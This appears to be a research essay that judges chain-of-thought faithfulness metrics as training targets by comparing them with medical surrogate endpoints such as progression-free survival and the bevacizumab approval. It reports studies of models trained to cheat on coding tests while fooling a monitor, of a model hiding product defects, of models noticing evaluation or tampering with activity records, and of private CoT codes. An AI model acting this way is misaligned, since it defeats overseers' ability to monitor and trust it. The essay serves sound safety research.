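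In advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on progression-free survival predicted its effect on overall survival fairly well. In 2007, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues analyzed ten older chemotherapy trials in *Progression-Free Survival Is a Surrogate for Survival in Advanced Colorectal Cancer*. The correlation between the two effects was 0.99, though it dropped to 0.74 when they left out one influential trial. A drug had to cut the rate of progression or death by at least 23% (a hazard ratio of 0.77) before they could predict any survival benefit. They then tested the fitted line on three newer trials of other drugs, and the results fell within the prediction intervals.

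Many of the same researchers tried this in metastatic breast cancer a year later, with 11 trials. Across individual patients, progression and survival correlated at 0.69. Across trials, the treatment effects on progression and survival correlated at 0.48, with a confidence interval that included zero. Patients with breast cancer often live long after their tumors grow, so later treatments and chance have more time to affect survival. The weak correlation across trials became important in the dispute over bevacizumab, a breast cancer drug.

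Whether time to progression tracks survival also depends on the type of drug. In a 2015 lung cancer trial, patients on nivolumab, which helps the immune system attack tumors, had a median of 2.3 months before progression, compared with 4.2 months on chemotherapy. But they lived longer, with a median of 12.2 months compared with 9.4. Some patients get no benefit from immune drugs while others respond for a very long time, and the median time to progression mostly doesn't reflect those long responses.

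Venetoclax had the opposite result in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Adding it to standard treatment increased the median time before progression from 11.5 to 22.4 months. But in the same trial, 41 of 194 patients on venetoclax had died by the first main analysis, compared with 11 of 97 on placebo. Infections seem to have caused many of the extra deaths.

A line fitted to chemotherapy trials would have given wrong predictions for both drugs. More chemotherapy trials wouldn't have helped, because the new drugs affected patients in ways that chemotherapy didn't.

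### Sixty training runs with faithfulness metrics

The nearest equivalent for CoTs is FaithMATE, which Sun and colleagues published in May 2026. It trains models on one faithfulness metric at a time and measures what happens to the others. Each run has four steps:

1. The model writes several CoTs for each question.
2. One metric scores them. The highest-scoring CoT becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one becomes the rejected example.
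3. The researchers train the model on these examples. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate the preferred CoTs. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), it learns to make the preferred CoTs more likely relative to the rejected ones.
4. All the metrics score the trained model's new CoTs, and the researchers subtract the scores from before training.

The experiments used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, and two multiple-choice datasets. OpenBookQA contains science questions that require combining a supplied fact with common sense, and LogiQA tests logic.

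Four of the six metrics were the corruption tests: truncation, inserted mistakes, paraphrasing and filler. The fifth, CC-SHAP, was too slow to train on, so they used it only for measurement. They call these five *contextual* because none of them changes the model. The sixth was the unlearning test, which they call *parametric* because it alters the model's parameters. They left out cue tests because their scores depend too much on how one decides whether a CoT has acknowledged the cue.

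The study covered every combination of three models, two datasets, two training methods and five training metrics, for a total of 60 runs. That is more data points than most medical analyses of surrogates have, but the runs are far from independent because they start from the same three models.

| Trained on | Scored on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| A corruption test | The unlearning test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
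| The unlearning test | The contextual tests | 47 of 55 (85%) |
| A corruption test | A different corruption test | 96 of 144 (67%) |

If training on one metric moved the others at random, they would improve in about half of the cases. Transfer between the corruption tests and the unlearning test was clearly better than that. Transfer among the corruption tests was weaker, even though they seem much more alike. It was slightly better on LogiQA (51 of 72 cases) than on OpenBookQA (45 of 72).

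Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning test is the more reliable training target because its gains spread more consistently. The counts support this only slightly, since 85% is barely more than 83%. Sun and colleagues also left one poorly performing setup, Llama with supervised fine-tuning on LogiQA, out of the 55 cases behind the 85% but apparently not out of the 48 behind the 83%. If all five missing cases had failed, the unlearning test's figure would be 78%.

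The size of the gains is a better argument for their conclusion. Training on the unlearning test recovered 83% of the gain that direct training achieved on the truncation test, and 86% on the filler test. Gains in the other direction varied a lot. On LogiQA, training on filler recovered about 79% of the possible gain on the unlearning test, while training on truncation recovered only 23%.

Which metric transfers best also depends on the data. Training on inserted mistakes improved other corruption scores in only 7 of 18 cases on OpenBookQA, the worst result of the four metrics, but in 14 of 18 on LogiQA, the best. Transfer also varied by model. On OpenBookQA, transfer among the corruption tests succeeded in 18 of 24 cases for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 13 for Gemma, so a developer who tested only Llama would have overestimated transfer for the other two.

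### What happened to Llama's scores

The results for DPO-trained Llama on OpenBookQA show this in detail. Higher scores are better on the first three tests, but the ideal paraphrasing score is zero.

| Llama trained on | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Filler | Paraphrasing (ideal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Truncation | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
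| Inserted mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on inserted mistakes nearly doubled that score, from 0.097 to 0.191. But the truncation score stayed at about 0.12, the filler score barely rose, and the paraphrasing score moved further from zero. A developer who tracked only the first score would think the training had worked very well.

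This pattern seems to extend beyond one model. Across all the models and datasets, training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the two tests may be in tension. A model does well on the inserted-mistake test by reacting to changes in its CoT, and on the paraphrasing test by ignoring changes that don't affect the meaning. It could raise its inserted-mistake score by checking each step more carefully, which would be a real improvement, or by becoming sensitive to any change, which would also make its paraphrasing score worse.

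In other rows, training on filler raised the truncation score more than training on truncation did, and training on truncation brought paraphrasing closer to zero than training on paraphrasing did. These differences are small, so some of the ranking may be noise. Picking the highest-scoring CoT for each question may also not be a very effective way to train for the chosen metric.

Sun and colleagues also merged models by adding together the weight changes from two kinds of training. When they merged the truncation and filler models, the truncation score rose to 0.376 and the filler score to 0.380, each more than twice what either model scored alone. The inserted-mistake score rose to 0.226. But the paraphrasing score moved to −0.040, almost twice as far from zero as before training.

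This pattern is consistent with a model that has become more sensitive to its text in general. The three scores that doubled or tripled all reward sensitivity, and the only score that penalizes it got worse. A developer who averaged the four scores would see a large improvement. The merged model may well rely more on its reasoning, but these tests can't show how much of the gain comes from greater reliance and how much from fragility.

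### Agreement between surrogates

Sun and colleagues say they don't claim to verify the metrics. Their study measures the trial-level association between two surrogates, because there is no measure of the true outcome, faithfulness itself, to use in the regression.

Two surrogate measures can agree and both be wrong. The drug torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL cholesterol, but more patients died taking it than in the control group. Faithfulness metrics could also agree and be wrong if training changes something other than faithfulness that affects all of them.

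Sun and colleagues found that when several contextual scores rose together, the main reason was probably that the reasoning had become more consistent with the answer. One question asks for a good way to improve health and states that rest is good for health. Before training, Qwen chose a spa trip but wrote that spas are mainly about beauty treatments or stress relief and might not improve health. After training, it wrote that a spa trip implies rest, which fits the stated fact.

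The second CoT is a better argument, but it isn't clearly more faithful. If the model chose the spa trip without reasoning in both cases, the awkward first version might have been closer to how it decided. Training on consistency rewards reasoning that supports the answer, and a made-up justification can do that as well as an accurate account can.

Greater accuracy might also explain some of the agreement, but it probably isn't the main explanation. On OpenBookQA, accuracy rose in every run, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points. On LogiQA it changed by less than a tenth of a point on average, yet the corruption tests transferred to each other slightly more often than on OpenBookQA.

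Disagreement between metrics is more informative than agreement. If one score improves while another gets worse, they can't both be tracking the model's overall faithfulness. FaithMATE can therefore show that a metric shouldn't be the only training target, much as Prentice's criteria can rule out a poor surrogate without validating a good one.

The study also applied only light optimization pressure. The models learned from CoTs they had already written, and the average gain was 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would let a model keep searching for new ways to score well, but the metrics were too slow to use with it. The unlearning test also doesn't work well on math or code, because removing a number or an operator from the model's knowledge damages its work on unrelated problems. The results therefore leave out much of what developers train reasoning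 models to do.

Researchers could turn FaithMATE into a test of validity by adding a held-out measure to every run. For example, they could give each trained model coding tasks with no honest solution and record how often a monitor catches the cheating. With 60 pairs of effects, each pairing the change in a metric with the change in the held-out measure, they could estimate an R² and a threshold for each metric. It would still be wise to group the runs by starting model, since 20 runs of Llama provide less independent evidence than runs of 20 different models.

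### Later models that need the text less

Even if a metric passed such a test on today's models, the results would help with the next model only if that model used its CoT in a similar way. It might not, because developers can change almost anything about a model from one generation to the next, whereas a new drug acts on the same human body as the old one.

OpenAI's November 2026 study tracked how well models reason without a chain of thought (CoT) and how well they control what their CoT contains. A rise in either would worry a developer, because the model could then reason outside the CoT or shape what a monitor reads in it.

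OpenAI found that reasoning without a CoT improves as base models get better at predicting text. Text prediction is usually measured by *perplexity*, where lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The link makes sense because some words are hard to predict without working something out. To predict what follows "37 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication before it writes anything.

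draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence that models built on lower-perplexity base models can do more without a CoT. The post goes further than this and concludes that improving perplexity causes the increase. A strong correlation between models can't establish that alone, since newer models usually differ in their size, data and design as well. But if the conclusion is right, the problem is hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of the first stage of training.

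Architecture also affects how much a model needs its written reasoning. As draganover notes, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers more than once before it writes each word. A late layer's result can therefore return to the early layers without first becoming text. The number of loops is limited, so very long chains of reasoning should still need the text, but the model can reason for longer before it does.

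According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute gave models math problems without letting them write out their work. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates, but the gap is large enough that errors in them probably don't matter much. The institute's findings appear in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

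Differences between models can alter what a corruption test measures. Suppose an older model needs its CoT to solve a problem, and truncating the CoT lowers the probability of its answer from 0.90 to 0.30. The score is the size of the drop, 0.60. A newer model writes exactly the same CoT but can also solve the problem without it, so truncation lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, for a score of 0.05. The lower score correctly shows that the newer model's answer depends less on the CoT. It doesn't show that the newer model's CoT is a less accurate account of the solution, though a developer who applied the older model's scale to both would probably conclude that it is.

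Training on the score could then make things worse. For the older model, relying on the text was the easiest way to get the right answer, so the score and the desired behavior went together. But the newer model could raise the score by becoming less sure of its answers whenever the text is damaged, without changing how it normally solves the problem.

### Later models that control the text better

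The evidence on whether models can control their CoTs is more mixed. In March 2026, OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models by telling them to follow rules about their CoTs. No current leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and one complied only 0.1% of the time. Models often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking the rule, then kept breaking it. Larger models had better control, but control was worse after more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning.

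OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase control doesn't necessarily conflict with this, since the effect could depend on the tasks or the amount of training. But a developer who had extended the March trend to later models would have expected the opposite result.

Control also hasn't risen steadily from one generation to the next. In October 2026, Cheng pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still had better control over its CoT than any current model. Nobody noticed when Google released it because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Google's models, including weaker ones, generally score higher on control than OpenAI's, so control may differ as much between developers as between generations.

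The AI Security Institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, 凤凰网科技 reports. They still struggle to do this when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. The result applies only to models told to leave something out, and the institute has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

A model's low control over its CoT under instructions offers limited protection against a bad training target. When OpenAI penalized flagged CoTs in a 2025 experiment, the model stopped revealing its cheating, though no one had instructed it to stop. Training can change what a model writes even if the model couldn't make the same change on request. Greater control could still speed this up, because a model that can already vary its CoT will produce more versions that training can reinforce.

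### What developers have reported about the newest models

OpenAI's reassuring December 2025 result about reinforcement learning applied to the models of the time. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, also showed that the tests could catch simple models trained to obscure their reasoning. Less than a year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was much less monitorable than earlier models, and Google DeepMind reported a decline for Gemini 4 Argon, according to 凤凰网科技.

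The chain of thought can still be useful despite these declines. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their activity, but their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. METR found no evidence that the model successfully tampered with its reasoning. The AI Security Institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

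The institute had expected some decline. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, Taylor and colleagues found that some of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. This is a reason to be careful with any forecast of how long a validated metric will last, even one from people who expected a decline.

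Newer models may also behave differently when someone is measuring them. 凤凰网科技 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, and that Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its CoT. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. If a model writes more careful CoTs on anything that looks like a test, a metric validated on test prompts might be less accurate on ordinary work.

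Testing a metric under different conditions can reveal part of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates monitorability under ordinary conditions from monitorability under adversarial ones, which include tests of CoT control and monitor evasion. A metric could have a high trial-level R² under ordinary conditions and a low one under adversarial conditions, and a single figure for both would hide the difference.

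Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) raises the possibility that models are getting both safer and harder to monitor. Researchers would then have fewer cases of misbehavior to check a metric against, as happened with sandbagging, and the remaining cases would be harder to recognize.

The colorectal cancer study fitted its line to older trials and then used it to predict the results of newer ones. A developer could test whether a metric carries over to new models in the same way, by fitting the relationship between the metric and a held-out measure on older models and using it to predict the change in that measure for the newest model. If the result falls outside the prediction interval, the old relationship no longer holds, and the developer has to estimate it again before relying on the metric.

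Outside researchers would currently struggle to test a metric across companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators: the naturalness and faithfulness of the chain of thought, and detection and uplift, which describe how well monitoring works. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none published all four.

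## Objectives designed to be trained on

Researchers designed most faithfulness metrics to test finished models, and only later asked what would happen if they trained models to raise the scores. Two recent methods use scores designed for training from the start. Counterfactual simulation training rewards a CoT for helping a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. Mutual-information training rewards a CoT for making the model's own output more predictable. Other researchers argue for training on self-consistency in general.

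### Counterfactual simulation training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train a model in five steps. They create the question pairs once and repeat the other four steps for up to six rounds:

1. Create a pair of questions. In a cue test, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and its partner is the same question without the cue. In a general test, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
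2. Run the model on both questions. It answers the original once in a cue test and 16 times in a general test.
3. Score each CoT. A second model, the *simulator*, reads the original question, the CoT and the answer, then predicts the model's answer to the partner question. The CoT scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Rewrite the failures. An untrained copy of the model rewrites each failing CoT until the simulator predicts correctly, or gives up after ten attempts.
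5. Train the model to make the passing CoTs more likely and the failing ones less likely.

This score penalizes false admissions as well as missing ones. Suppose a question has two options and the professor favors B. If the model answers B but would have answered A without the professor, the CoT has to show this, or the simulator will wrongly predict B for the version without the professor. If the model would have answered B anyway, a CoT that claims to defer to the professor will lead the simulator to wrongly predict A. A CoT that always claims to have followed the cue is therefore penalized whenever the cue had no effect.

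Hase and Potts also run a simulator that is given the answer but not the CoT. They give extra weight to examples where the CoT turns this simulator's wrong prediction right or its right prediction wrong. A CoT can usually correct the prediction only when the cue changed the answer, so the extra weight also teaches the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the influence of cues roughly constant in larger models. A higher weight could make a model more open about the influence of cues but also more easily influenced by them.

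### Where the gains appeared

The method worked well on the cues used in training. With gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the simulator's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points across four datasets. It also rose by 35 points on MMLU, which matches the abstract's headline figure, though the abstract calls it accuracy. On one set of logic problems, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. The simulator that couldn't see the CoT did no better than before, so the gain came from the CoT text and not from changes in the answers. In a direct comparison on MMLU, the method raised G-mean by 27 points, compared with 5 for verbalization fine-tuning.

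Gains on general questions were only about 2 points, and not all of that came from the CoT. The advantage of seeing the CoT grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic problems and from 1.5 to 3 points on one set of ethics questions. On two other datasets, the simulator improved only because the model's answers had become more predictable, and on MMLU it didn't improve.

One likely reason is that a model can't explain the right thing if it doesn't know what will change. When Hase and Potts moved the cue to the partner question and rewarded the model for describing in advance how it would respond, the model guessed which of the six training cues to talk about.

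The gains on cue tests extended to six cues absent from training. For Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, G-mean on the unseen cues rose from 35% to 70%. A smaller model trained on MMLU also improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, including medical exam questions.

But the method mostly failed on cues against an answer, such as a hidden comment that marks one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts trained Qwen3-235B on four cues of this kind. The model learned the training examples perfectly, yet its G-mean on new questions rose only from 53% to 57%. With cues in favor of an answer, its G-mean rose from 34% to 72%.

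All the questions had two options, so "not A" gives the same advice as "B". A model that had learned to report whatever changed its answer should have handled both. The result suggests that the model learned something narrower, tied to the cue's wording. Hase and Potts note that language models have often handled negation badly.

Results also depend on how a developer trains on the score. Hase and Potts compared two methods that used the same score, rewriting and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean that rewriting reached in two, and it made the CoTs about a third longer. On unseen cues, it leveled off at 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. This is a small example of Prentice's point that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments.

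### Whether another simulator would agree

In the main experiments, the simulator that supplied the training signal also graded the result. Hase and Potts got good results with simulators from both the Qwen and DeepSeek families, so the method doesn't depend on using one particular family. But that doesn't show that CoTs trained with a Qwen simulator would be equally useful to a DeepSeek simulator. The rewriting step keeps going until one particular simulator is right, which could favor phrasing that only this simulator interprets correctly.

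For cue tests, I would be surprised if the gains vanished with a new reader, because the trained CoTs are so explicit.

In one of them, Qwen3-235B argues for option A on a legal question, then writes that it will defer to a Stanford professor who favors B. Almost any reader could tell that it would have answered A without the professor. The 2-point gains on general questions depend on subtler wording and may be less robust. Grading the saved CoTs with a second simulator would be an easy way to check.

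Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model worked out A and then deferred. The training examples came from a copy of the model that Hase and Potts had told to state the cue's influence. The score tests what the CoT implies about the model's other answers, and that covers only part of how the model reached this one.

### What mutual information measures

*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a model cheats on half of its attempts at a coding task. If its CoTs look the same either way, they carry no information about whether it will cheat. If a reader can always tell from the CoT, they carry one bit, the most possible for an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. For a prompt Q, a CoT C and an output O,

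I(O; C | Q)

is the information that the CoT gives about the output beyond what the prompt already gives.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved that this quantity must be above zero for a CoT to help a monitor. If the CoT says nothing new about the output, it can't say anything new about a property of the output, such as whether the code cheats. They also proved a limit on how much an ideal monitor can gain from reading the CoT:

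gain in accuracy ≤ √(2 × information about the property)

The information here is in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. If a CoT carries 0.02 nats about whether the model will cheat, reading it can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

But high mutual information with the output doesn't guarantee any gain. The information may be irrelevant. For example, a CoT that lists the function names in a program helps predict the program but may not reveal whether it cheats. A monitor may also be unable to interpret the information, because mutual information doesn't depend on what words normally mean. If a model always wrote "I will cheat" before honest code and "I will solve this properly" before cheating, its CoT would still carry a full bit of information about whether the code cheats.

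### How the training works

To turn this into a reward, the researchers sample several CoTs and outputs for the same prompt. For each output they calculate

reward = log (probability given its own CoT / average probability given all the sampled CoTs)

and divide by the output's length. The probabilities come from the model itself. If an output has a probability of 0.4 after its own CoT and an average of 0.1 across all of them, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39 before the division. If every CoT makes the output equally likely, the reward is zero. The calculation needs no labels and no monitor, so training doesn't point the model toward a particular monitor to evade.

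Anwar and colleagues built their October 2026 method on this reward. They cap it at the 75th percentile within each group so that training concentrates on the less informative CoTs. They also limit how far training can change the outputs that follow a given CoT, which discourages the model from giving its words a new private meaning.

### Results on three degraded models

The October study began with models whose CoTs other training had made less useful.

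One model tested was a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to write shorter CoTs. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4, as judged by another language model. Mutual-information training recovered 56% of the loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% on another broad exam and only 24% on competition math, so the abstract's "most or all" overstates the recovery for this model. Judge models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave the GPQA CoTs higher scores after the training, by similar amounts. But rewarding longer CoTs worked about as well in this case.

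Another was a customer-support model that had learned to hide product defects and had read documents about a monitor that looks for such concealment. It initially denied known defects 56% of the time, and a monitor caught 40% of the denials. After training, it denied them 25% of the time, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

The hardest case was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to pass visible coding tests while fooling a monitor. They varied the limit on how much outputs could change, where a higher number allows more change:

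| Limit | Cheating | Fully correct code | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 38% | 27% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 27% | 49% | 37% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 30% | 41% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 33% | 39% | 55% | 12% |
| No limit | 11% | 21% | 55% | 20% |

At a limit of 0.4, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating. But cheating had become much rarer, so undetected cheating fell from 85% of all solutions to about 17%. A reward for length produced CoTs just as long, yet the monitor caught only 4% of the cheating.

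The table is also close to the dose-response study that other metrics lack. Recall rose as the limit loosened from 0.2 to 1.0, but correct code was most common at 0.4. False alarms stayed at 4% up to 0.4, then ranged from 12% to 20%. A developer who tracked only recall would have loosened the limit too far. Each setting had only three to five runs, and results varied a lot at the looser ones, so the turning point is uncertain.

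Anwar and colleagues chose 0.4 before the final test, based on recall and false alarms during training. The reward needs no monitor or labels, but this choice used both, so the monitor's score is not fully held out in this experiment, even though the final test used new problems.

### Honest work or honest descriptions of cheating

A model can become easier to monitor by admitting that it cheats or by switching to honest work that it describes accurately. Either change can raise mutual information. To see which had happened, Anwar and colleagues had the original cheating model write code from the trained models' CoTs. It produced fully correct code 48% of the time, compared with 12% after its own CoTs. The trained models did no better with the same CoTs. Most of the improvement therefore came from different reasoning that the original model could already act on.

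The remaining cheating was also easier to detect. Recall was still about 38% on problems where the original model had cheated too, and 42% on the type of cheating it had used most, so the improvement wasn't because the trained models cheated only on easier cases.

### Results on models without induced damage

Anwar and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that nobody had deliberately degraded. They asked monitors to predict from part of a CoT whether the model's response to a harmful request would be safe. On three benchmarks, one monitor's balanced accuracy started between 64% and 68% and rose by 5 to 11 points. The CoTs became slightly shorter, so longer CoTs can't explain the gain.

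The evidence on faithfulness itself is weaker. In the coding and customer-support experiments, truncating the CoT changed the outcome more after training, but this was not the case on the safety benchmarks. In tests on science questions and ethical judgments, slightly more CoTs contained a passage that clearly shifted the final answer. The 95% intervals overlapped in every comparison, so those differences could be due to chance.

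### What could raise mutual information without raising faithfulness

The simplest way to game the metric is to copy the answer into the CoT. When Anwar and colleagues removed the copies they could detect and graded the CoTs again, monitorability barely changed.

A private code is harder to rule out. In the earlier study, Anwar and colleagues rewarded a small Qwen model for solving equations while convincing a monitor that it would get them wrong. They then added the mutual-information reward. In one of five runs, the model gave up on fooling the monitor. In three, it left out steps or wrote mistakes that it then ignored. In the last, it wrote CoTs that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest mutual information, but the model failed at the equations. The reward uses the model's own probabilities, so a code that only the model understands can still earn full reward. Using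 another model's probabilities should discourage this, but the researchers left that for later work.

Training can also exploit errors in the estimate. In the October study, the compressed gpt-oss-120b produced CoTs nearly four times as long without the limit on output changes as with it. Accuracy fell from 47% to 27%, and the language model judge rated the CoTs as less monitorable. The limit can also affect whether a behavior becomes more or less common. In the earlier study, Qwen3-32B mentioned that it might be in a test in 12% of its CoTs. That share rose to 28% under a tight limit and fell to 7% under a loose one, with one run at each setting.

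A more basic problem is that a CoT can predict an answer without explaining it. Suppose the model follows the cue pointing to fish, in the question about cancer risk, half the time. A CoT that argues for fish on invented grounds predicts the answer perfectly, so it earns the full reward without mentioning the cue. If the model follows the cue every time, the CoT earns no reward for predicting the answer because the answer never varies. The training gives the model no incentive to disclose the cue in either case. Mutual-information training is therefore better suited to predicting what a model will do than to finding out why.

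In the earlier study, when training rewarded a coding model for passing tests and satisfying a monitor, mutual information had an average correlation of 0.84 with the monitor's accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.19 once the reward included mutual information. This drop is weak evidence of Goodhart's law, because both measures now stayed high, which left little variation to correlate. The monitor's final accuracy is better evidence, and it was nearly as high as when training rewarded that accuracy directly. On a third task, translating math statements into formal language, the correlation was close to zero from the start, and the reward helped less.

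### The case for training on self-consistency

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary training judges each answer separately, although many faults show up only when someone compares answers. A reply that agrees with the user may look reasonable until the model gives the opposite reply to a user with the opposite opinion. They propose training on a function that gives 0 when a set of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't.

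Counterfactual simulation tests a chain of thought (CoT) by changing whatever the CoT named as decisive and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Pres and colleagues regard this as another form of self-consistency. They argue mainly that it is often easier to specify how two answers should relate than to specify either answer, and easier for a model to spot an inconsistency than to avoid one. That would be useful for faithfulness, which has no ground-truth labels.

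They note that a model could stay consistent by giving a cautious non-answer to everything. To prevent this, they would combine consistency with ordinary rewards for being helpful or limit how far the model can drift. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy in models built to study it.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a model can be consistent and still omit one of its reasons. Suppose a model approves loans only for applicants who earn more than $50,000 and are under 65. It approves a 40-year-old and cites only her income in its CoT. When the tester lowers her income below $50,000, the model refuses, as the CoT implied. The model can pass every such test without mentioning age, because the tests change only what the CoT names. A cue test avoids this problem for the cues it includes, since the tester chooses what to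 change, but the tester still has to think of including age.

Pres and colleagues propose a framework and don't report a training run of their own, so the evidence for the three approaches is very uneven:

| | Held-out measures | Unseen conditions | Training pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | Task accuracy | Six new cues, three new datasets | Up to six rounds on 1,000 questions or fewer |
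| Mutual information | Hidden coding tests, several monitors and judges | New prompts, two new datasets for the compressed model | 50 to 3,000 steps |
| Self-consistency | None | None | None |

Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well their gains would survive further training or deliberate evasion. The same is true of the gains from counterfactual simulation, which Hase and Potts didn't combine with training for correct answers. A developer would probably want to keep training a model for other purposes, and that could undo the gains.

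The coding experiment could already provide a rough estimate of the trial-level association. It includes 17 runs across the five settings in the table, each with a measured change in mutual information and in the monitor's recall. Plotting one change against the other would show whether runs that raised mutual information more also made cheating easier to catch. However, all 17 runs started from the same model, so the result would be weak evidence about other models.

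## Deciding when a metric may be used as a training target

Developers can't wait for perfect evidence about a metric before training a model on it. Drug regulators face a similar problem, because patients with a fatal disease can't always wait for long trials. Regulators have rules for acting on a surrogate measure that may turn out to be wrong, and decades of experience with how those rules work.

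### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts surrogates by how much evidence supports them. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three classes:

- A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation.
- A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or population studies, but not enough clinical data to confirm that it predicts benefit.
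- A *validated* surrogate has a clear biological rationale and strong clinical evidence that a treatment's effect on it predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure qualifies for stroke, because trials of many different drugs showed that lowering it prevents strokes.

A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval, while one that is reasonably likely to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, which the FDA reserves for serious diseases. The company must then run confirmatory trials to check that patients benefit. If the trials fail, or the company doesn't pursue them diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure. Draft FDA guidance also covers a requirement that the confirmatory trial be underway before approval or soon after it.

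The FDA may be getting stricter about surrogates. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the agency prefers clinical outcomes "when feasible" in the new draft and describes surrogates as an alternative.

### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab (Avastin) shows how accelerated approval works when improving a surrogate doesn't clearly improve the outcome it stands for. In the E2100 trial, women with metastatic breast cancer took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab delayed tumor growth by a median of 5.5 months but didn't significantly lengthen survival. The death rate was 13% lower with bevacizumab, with a 95% confidence interval from 28% lower to 5% higher.

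The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approval in December 2007, partly because they doubted that slower tumor growth was a benefit in itself. The FDA granted accelerated approval anyway in February 2008, on the condition that the manufacturer, Genentech, submit two more trials. Pazdur (2010), in *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication*, gives the results:

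| Trial | Chemotherapy in both groups | Cut in the rate of progression | Median delay in progression |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 52% | 5.5 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 38% | 0.9 months |
| RIBBON1 | Taxane or anthracycline | 36% | 1.2 months |
| RIBBON1 | Capecitabine | 31% | 2.9 months |

Bevacizumab slowed tumor growth in every comparison, but none of these trials showed a significant gain in survival. In the colorectal cancer trials described earlier, a 23% cut in the rate of progression or death was enough to predict longer survival. All four results in the table exceed that, so a developer shouldn't assume a threshold from one setting applies in another.

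Pazdur, who directed the FDA's cancer drug office, suggested that the first result may have been partly luck. The investigators stopped E2100 early, after 65% of the planned events, and interim estimates vary more than final ones. He also noted that about 80% of the progression events came from measurements of tumors, mainly on scans. Most of the women had few or no symptoms when they enrolled, and Genentech had no evidence that the drug delayed symptoms. The drug also caused more serious side effects and killed about 1 in 100 patients who took it.

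In December 2010, the FDA proposed withdrawing the approval. Genentech requested a hearing, where the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, R&D World reported. The FDA's commissioner ended the approval on November 18, 2011, almost four years after it was granted and two years after Genentech submitted the disappointing results, according to dates in the Federal Register (2012).

Some women said bevacizumab (Avastin) had worked for them. The FDA replied in *Questions and Answers about Avastin* (2010) that nobody can tell from individual cases whether the drug or the chemotherapy was responsible. The same problem arises if a developer points to a few impressively honest chains of thought from a trained model.

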